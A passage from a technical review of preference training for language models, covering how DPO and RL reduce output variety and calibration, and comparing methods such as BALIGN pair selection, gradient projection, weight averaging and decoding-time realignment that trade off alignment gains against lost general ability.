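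Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, change the direction of the KL divergence. They weight it by the reference model's probabilities, which heavily penalises a policy for dropping answers the reference model gives. They apply this penalty only to problems the starting model already solves reliably, and use no penalty on the rest. In tests on mathematics and database queries, the method outperformed GRPO both with a single attempt and with several. Models trained with the usual penalty, or with none, solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training.

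GX-Chen and colleagues prove that reversing the divergence does not by itself produce variety, because the optimum still depends on the reward. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because they used no reward on problems the starting model had mastered. On those problems, the penalty only trained the model to keep producing the starting model's correct answers.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

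These arguments concern the preference stage, but much of the loss can happen before it. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks. The table shows changes in average embedding distance as a percentage of the pretrained model's average.

| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
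|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models. Instruct's supervised data came from a wider range of sources, and Instruct lost less variety than Think during supervised fine-tuning and more during DPO. DPO may have removed little variety from Think because little was left. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu, which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. The contrast with Think suggests that neither stage is always the cause of lost variety.

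Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to avoid supervised data from only one or two models. The comparison gives this advice some support but does not isolate the number of sources, because the two datasets also differed in content and format, and Instruct's supervised stage began from Think's supervised model. That stage recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. Both lines ended with nearly the same variety, an effective number of about 1.8 distinct responses, down from 3.4. The data seems to have affected when variety was lost more than how much was lost.

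RL-Zero kept most of its variety despite training without a KL penalty, so removing the penalty does not always cause collapse. But it also learned much less than Think. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think, and they may have stayed varied partly because they changed little. The type of reward also made some difference. Versions trained to follow checkable instructions kept 99% of the original variety, and those trained on code kept 88%.

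Results for other algorithms are hard to tell apart. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. All four had similar average variety, a measure that combines wording and meaning, but they differed more on embedding distance alone.

### How much of the loss was only mistakes

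Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in variety among all responses with the fall among correct ones to find out how much of the loss came from removing wrong answers.

| Task | Loss that remains among correct answers | Loss from removing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 17% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 36–43% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62% |
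| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% | over 90% |

In programming, then, most of the apparent loss of variety was an improvement, though embedding distance can miss differences in how programs work. Think's correct HumanEval solutions were fairly uniform in program structure.

The narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling 16 answers and keeping the most frequent. On school mathematics, voting added 24 points to the pretrained model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's. Think was already at 93% and had little room to improve, so a comparison between equally accurate models is fairer. On a set of algebra problems, two models both scored about 49% on the first try. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

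Creative writing has no answer key to separate useful variety from mistakes. Training made individual stories better but more alike. After training, the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while a model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

### Annotators' taste for the typical

Preference data can narrow a model's outputs even if labellers agree and the reward model makes no errors. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that Zhang, Yu and colleagues found in 2025 that annotators tend to favour responses to which a pretrained model assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct ones. Collecting more labels does not remove this *typicality bias*, because the labels themselves reflect it.

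Suppose the reward is a response's quality plus $a$ times its log-probability under the reference model. The best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+a/\beta}\,e^{\text{quality}/\beta}.$$

When $a$ and β are both 0.1, the policy squares the reference probabilities. Three equally good answers with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% end up with 78%, 20% and 2%. Without the bias, they would keep their original shares.

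Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Models typically answer this request with a varied list, rather than the most familiar joke they typically give when asked for only one.

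Karouzos and colleagues stopped Think from reasoning before it answered. Variety did not return, and accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six checkable tasks. They conclude that changes at the time of use alone cannot recover lost variety, but they tested only this one change, and the result does not rule out remedies that ask for several answers at once.

### Models that vary too much

A model can also be more varied than the people it imitates. Skobelev and colleagues measure how often two independent responses from a model to the same prompt match, and divide this by how often two people's responses match. If people split 60/40 between two responses, two people chosen at random match 52% of the time. If a policy splits 98/2, two of its responses match about 96% of the time, so the ratio is about 1.8. A ratio above 1 means the policy has too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means it has too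 much.

The tests covered four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the models played survey respondents, three of them had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the measure was similarity of program structure, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers. Some of this extra variety may come from mistakes, since the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

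Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they had started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every median ratio was within 10% of 1. Smaller datasets could move the ratio further from 1, and one Qwen model that had started near 1 rose to 2.2 on an American survey before recovering. A ratio of 1 does not prove that a model is accurate. If people split 60/40 and the model splits 40/60, the ratio is exactly 1, but the model has the majority wrong.

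### Calibration

A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To compute *expected calibration error*, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 95% confidence and gets 80% right, then answers another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the error is 0.10. A model could get an error of zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence, but this would not help anyone tell good answers from bad. Researchers therefore often also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

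GPT-4 is the best-known case of lost calibration. In 2023, OpenAI reported that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that post-training made the match much worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites studies from 2022 to 2025 that found the same pattern more generally.

Amplifying majorities would produce this overconfidence. If training raises a model's confidence in an answer from 60% to 98%, its choice and accuracy stay the same, but its confidence is now far too high. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) adds that DPO trains a model to rank responses, and that continuing to raise the preferred response's probability improves the ranking score whether or not that probability is realistic.

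Slocum and colleagues measured calibration on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU. DPO made a supervised Mistral model clearly less calibrated. Soft Preference Learning with a high enough $\alpha$ made it better calibrated than before preference training, with similar accuracy. However, the theory implies only that the model's probabilities will match the share of labellers who prefer each answer, and 60% of labellers can prefer a false answer.

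For multiple-choice questions, a higher sampling temperature is a simpler repair. In the 60/40 example at β = 0.1, a temperature of 10 restores the original split exactly. That works for a single token chosen from a short list, but at such a temperature a paragraph would be gibberish. Newer repairs adjust confidence more selectively:

- Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes, uses the better-calibrated pretrained model as a guide for the post-trained one and needs no labelled answers.
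- *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trains with an entropy objective that reduces overconfidence, together with a task objective that preserves the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.
- *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) deals with confidence that a model states in words. It takes a response with a confidence for each claim, raises the figures for true claims and lowers them for false ones, then uses DPO to prefer the corrected version. The two versions differ only in confidence, so the training signal is cleaner than in reinforcement learning, where sampled responses also make different claims.

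*TUR-DPO* (2026) gives less weight to preference pairs that seem unreliable, and reports lower calibration error than both DPO and supervised fine-tuning. Adding harmless distractions to the prompts raised DPO's error by 0.02 and changed TUR-DPO's by at most 0.01. These figures come partly from the confidence of separate verifiers and judges, so they are weaker evidence about whether the model's own probabilities can be trusted.

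## Methods that give up less of one for the other

A method that trains a model less will usually damage it less. Suppose ordinary DPO gains 8 points on a preference test and loses 5 points of general ability, while a new method gains 6 and loses 2. The new method may be better, or ordinary DPO might have given the same result with a higher β or an earlier stop. To find out, researchers have to run ordinary DPO at several settings. The new method improves the trade-off if every ordinary run that gains 6 points loses more than 2, but if one of them loses only 2, the new method has just reached another point on the existing trade-off curve.

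Trained models fall well short of the ideal curve of reward against KL divergence, which no method can beat, so there is room to improve the trade-off. Two policies at the same divergence can also retain different abilities. Mixing in pretraining text and training on a model's own answers take advantage of both facts. Likelihood terms, separate coefficients for variety, and changes to DPO's loss have similar aims. Other methods select the preference pairs, restrict the direction of each update, average the weights of two models, or combine two models' predictions during generation.

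### Selecting the preference pairs

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* introduces BALIGN, which gives each preference pair a risk score based on three features, keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and runs ordinary DPO on them.

One component of the score is the *reference margin*, the gap between the average log-probabilities per token that the reference model gives to the chosen and rejected responses. If the reference model already strongly favours the chosen response, the model being trained can learn little from the pair. DPO still initially weights the pair as heavily as any other, because the gradient weight starts at one half for every pair. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the paper argues, reversing that preference takes a large change in the parameters. This part of the argument is weaker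 because DPO rewards any improvement over the reference model, even without a reversal. For Llama, the score counts a positive margin three times as heavily as a negative one of the same size.

The second feature is the difference in length. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average log-ratios per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The preference margin then splits into two parts:

$$m = \frac{\bar r_w+\bar r_l}{2}\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big) + \big(\bar r_w-\bar r_l\big)\,\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2}.$$

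Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises every token's log-probability by 0.1 in both. The margin is then 10 nats, entirely because of the difference in length, although the model has learned nothing about which content is better. A large length gap can therefore produce large updates that carry little information about quality.

The third is how similar a pair's vocabulary is to that of a sample of general data, with rarer words counting for more. The paper argues that training on pairs with similar vocabulary changes the parameters that general abilities use, while the gradients of dissimilar pairs are nearly at right angles to those of general data.

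To test each feature, the team sorted the pairs in HH-RLHF into fifths by risk and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each fifth. In the table, the first number is the average drop in points across five benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. The second is the gain in preference accuracy on unseen pairs, measured from the model's log-probabilities.

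| Risk | Reference margin | Length gap | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest fifth | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The preference pairs with the most extreme reference margins caused the most forgetting and improved alignment relatively little, so dropping them should help both alignment and stability. Pairs with larger length gaps also tended to cause more forgetting. Pairs with more similar responses did not, which contradicts the gradient argument, but the most similar pairs produced the smallest gains in alignment.

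BALIGN rescales the three scores and adds them. Training on 5% of the pairs also cuts the number of updates to about a twentieth, so the fairest comparison is with training on a random 5%. The next table again gives points lost, then points gained.

| Model and data | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama 8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
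| Qwen 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen 7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Much of the protection against forgetting comes from using less data. When Llama was trained on the harmlessness pairs, random selection prevented nearly as much forgetting as BALIGN did, but BALIGN gained 3.8 points more. On the helpfulness pairs, BALIGN led to 1.2 points less forgetting than random selection, but 1.1 of those points came from HumanEval, where the two models differed by nine problems out of 164.

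The team also varied β from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that BALIGN kept a better balance than the competing selection methods at every value. Varying β is the right way to test whether a method improves the trade-off curve. But preference accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of the answers a model generates, and the evidence comes from one dataset and two models, with no repeat runs reported. BALIGN adds at most one pass of the reference model over the data, and training on only 5% of the pairs saves far more computation than that.

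### Restricting the direction of each update

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, keep all the training data but change the updates. They compute the gradient of the loss on a small sample of general data, then subtract from each safety gradient its component along this general gradient. For a small step, the change in the general loss is roughly the inner product of the general gradient and the step, so a step at right angles to that gradient leaves the loss almost unchanged.

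Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of the general loss is (1, 1), and the gradient of the safety loss is (1, −3). The inner product of the two gradients is −2 and the squared length of the general gradient is 2, so the component to remove from the safety gradient is −1 × (1, 1). Subtracting it leaves (2, −2).

| Update | Step | Change in general loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
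| Ordinary | (−0.1, 0.3) | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Projected | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0 | −0.8 |

The projected step makes a fifth less progress on safety and leaves the general loss unchanged. The rule also removes overlap that would help. If the safety gradient were (3, −1), an ordinary step would lower the general loss by 0.2, and the projection would cancel that improvement.

A model has billions of parameters, but the main experiments protected only two directions, one from 200 examples of helpful answers and one from 200 examples about truthfulness. Abilities that depend on other directions have no protection. The gradients also go out of date as the model changes, so the team recomputed them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in supervised fine-tuning. In a DPO run where the team never recomputed the gradients, the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell as far as it did without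 any protection.

The team trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or one followed by the other. The table shows results for the combined pipeline. "Safety" is the score on StrongReject, a test of resisting harmful requests, and "instructions" is the score on IFEval.

| Method | Llama 8B: safety | Llama 8B: instructions | Qwen 7B: safety | Qwen 7B: instructions |
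|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 44.8 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 95.5 | 51.9 |
| General data mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| Weights averaged afterwards | 83.3 | 62.1 | 73.4 | 60.4 |
| Projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 97.1 | 64.0 |

On Qwen, projection beat ordinary training on both tests, so it cannot have helped just by weakening the training. It also beat the other two remedies in the table. A LoRA adapter scored 100 on safety but only 29.4 on instruction following. On Llama, projection lost 5 points on safety and gained 14 on instruction following, and it lowered the score on another safety test, WildChat, from 59.4 to 45.8. This could be the same tradeoff that weaker training would produce, but the team ran each alternative at only one setting, so the question remains open.

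The paper's main reported result is less informative. Projection raises the average gain from 34% to 43% on Qwen and from 20% to 33% on Llama, but the average is of relative changes over ten benchmarks, including SimpleQA, where the original models get only 2% to 3% of questions right. Qwen scored 0.5% on SimpleQA after ordinary training and 3.0% with projection, and this difference accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement in its average. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement.

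The method also worked with DPO on smaller Qwen models, raising the safety score by about 5 points at both 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The benefit for instruction following was 6.3 points on the smaller model but only 0.4 on the larger. Sun and colleagues report that projection lengthened a supervised run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while a run with 10,000 general examples mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes.

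### Averaging the weights

A developer can also train as usual and then move the finished model part of the way back. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before preference training and $\theta$ for the weights after it, the averaged model uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This takes no further training and makes the model no slower to run. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense, but models fine-tuned from the same starting point often perform well all along the straight line between them.

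*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares weight averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA adapters and distillation from the original model. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, trained mostly by repeated fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, and tested each method at a range of strengths. Averaging gave the best trade-off between reward and retained ability in nearly every comparison. It also outperformed a KL penalty in PPO runs and, on two of three benchmarks, replaying pretraining text, even when there was four times as much replayed text as preference training data. Averaging beat early stopping across a range of settings, which suggests that its benefit did not come only from undoing some of the training.

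They suggest that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, which are less likely to fail together than the features of either model alone. They prove this only for a simplified classifier, but the explanation fits one experiment, in which averaging just the layers nearest the input improved both reward and general ability. They therefore divided the network into three blocks and chose a separate $\alpha$ for each. On two 7-billion-parameter chat models, this version slightly improved the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, from 8.1% to 9.3% and from 11.3% to 11.5%, along with reading, common-sense and translation scores.

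*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) builds weight averaging into reinforcement learning. During each run, the KL penalty measures the policy's distance from a running average of its own weights, which moves 1% of the way towards the policy at every step. The method then combines several separately trained policies, averages the result with the starting model, and begins the next round from that average. With Gemma 7B, this produced higher reward than ordinary training at the same KL divergence. Comparing methods at equal divergence is a fair way to test whether one improves the trade-off, but the reward here was the proxy reward used in training, not a gold reward. The finished model needs no extra compute to run, but every round of training requires several reinforcement learning runs.

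Later work shows that the result depends on which abilities researchers measure. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) averaged pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which partly undoes all of post-training, not only the preference stage. The table shows results for Gemma-3 12B. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and ToxiGen tests safety, with a higher ToxiGen score being better.

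| Weight on the tuned model | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

At a weight of 0.4, the merged model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and much better calibrated than the tuned one. But it lost nearly half of the tuned model's score for following instructions and almost all of its gain in safety. Even at a weight of 0.9, which preserved instruction following, the merged model lost 28 points on ToxiGen. The best weight for accuracy and calibration can therefore be a poor choice overall.

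The benefits for accuracy and calibration also appeared in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, and within the Gemma family they were larger for bigger models. Hu and colleagues tested only one Qwen model for the safety problem and found it there too. The model's ToxiGen score fell from 83 to 58 at a weight of 0.9.

Averaging two models' weights can fail entirely when training moves the models too far apart. *LEMUR* (2026) describes two policies for controlling a simulated robot, trained from the same initial weights for slightly different goals. Averaging their weights did not produce an adequate compromise.

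### Mixing two models during generation

A developer can instead leave both models alone and combine their predictions. In theory, this gives the best policy for a different β without retraining. Write $\pi^*_\beta$ for the best policy at β, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Raising its ratio to the reference model to a power $\lambda$ and multiplying by the reference probability gives

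$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]^{\lambda} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)/\beta}}{Z^{\lambda}}.$$

$Z^\lambda$ is the same for every response, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes it. The result is the best policy for a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. Before rescaling, the log-probability of each response is $\lambda$ times the trained model's plus $1-\lambda$ times the reference model's.

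In the three-response example, the reference probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the best policy at β = 1 gives 28%, 38% and 34%. With $\lambda = 2$, the formula squares each trained probability and divides it by the reference probability, which gives 0.13, 0.48 and 1.18. Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives 7%, 27% and 66%, which is the best policy at β = 0.5.

This is exact for whole responses if training reached the best policy at β. But a language model generates one token at a time, and there are too many possible responses to rescale over all of them. The method instead mixes the two models' log-probabilities for the next token and rescales over the vocabulary at each position. This ignores how changing β should affect the choice between openings.

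Suppose the reference model starts with X or Y equally often. X always leads to an answer with a reward of 0.69, while Y leads to a reward of 0 half the time and 1.10 the other half. At β = 1, the average of $e^{r}$ is 2 after either opening, so the best policy also chooses X and Y equally often. Mixing the two models token by token therefore gives Y a 50% share for every $\lambda$. At a lower β, however, the best policy favours Y, because Y can lead to the answer with the highest reward. The correct share of Y is 56% at $\lambda = 2$ and 97% at $\lambda = 10$.

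In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how much this error matters in practice. They trained a summarisation model at β = 0.1, then used mixing to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also trained a separate model at each of those values. A larger language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and the mixed and retrained models performed similarly, even with $\lambda$ above 1. Both did better with a β below 0.1. With a chat model, a $\lambda$ of 10 produced text that began to lose coherence.

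The method aims to reproduce what retraining would give, so it is mainly a way to move along the trade-off curve between alignment and stability without retraining each time. It roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. A developer can avoid that by using it only to find a good β and then retraining once. Averaging the two models' weights takes even less computation, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse.

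Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, instead trained a single model to imitate the mixture, which removes the extra computation during generation. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the reference and a version further trained on mathematics as the trained model. The imitation stage took 200 steps.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
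|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.0% | 80.2% | – |
| Trained model | 37.5% | 85.2% | 34% |
| Imitation, λ = 1.5 | 41.3% | 85.2% | 37% |
| Imitation, λ = 2 | 37.5% | 85.0% | 42% |
| Imitation, λ = 10 | 29.6% | 81.6% | 51% |
| Second round, λ = 2 | 29.2% | 81.4% | 55% |

The paper claims a 55% reduction in tokens "without any loss in performance", but this is true only relative to the reference model. The second-round model scored 8 points below the trained model on AIME 2024. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the new model was at least as accurate as the trained one and slightly more concise, which may be a small real improvement. But its lead on AIME 2024 is 9 correct answers in 240 attempts, and without a run at $\lambda = 1$ it is unclear how much of that lead came from the additional training itself.

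Zhu and colleagues also tested ordinary token-by-token mixing on chat models trained with DPO. The table gives win rates, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: mixed, λ = 2 | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: mixed, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
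| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |

Mixing clearly helped the two larger models, but results for the smaller ones were inconsistent or worse. (The two smaller models have identical AlpacaEval scores even before the length correction, so one may be a copying error.) A $\lambda$ of 2 corresponds to half the original β, but the comparison includes no DPO model retrained with the halved β. The large gains may therefore mean only that the original β was too high.

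To avoid keeping two full models in memory, the team also trained one extra layer at the bottom of the network. The model processes each prompt with and without this layer and mixes the two predictions. Generation is still slower than with an ordinary model. With Qwen2.5 7B, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 increased the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.7% to 31.0%, but the score on follow-up questions in MT-Bench, a chat test marked out of ten, fell from 6.7 to 5.6. Full DPO training scored 7.8 on those questions.
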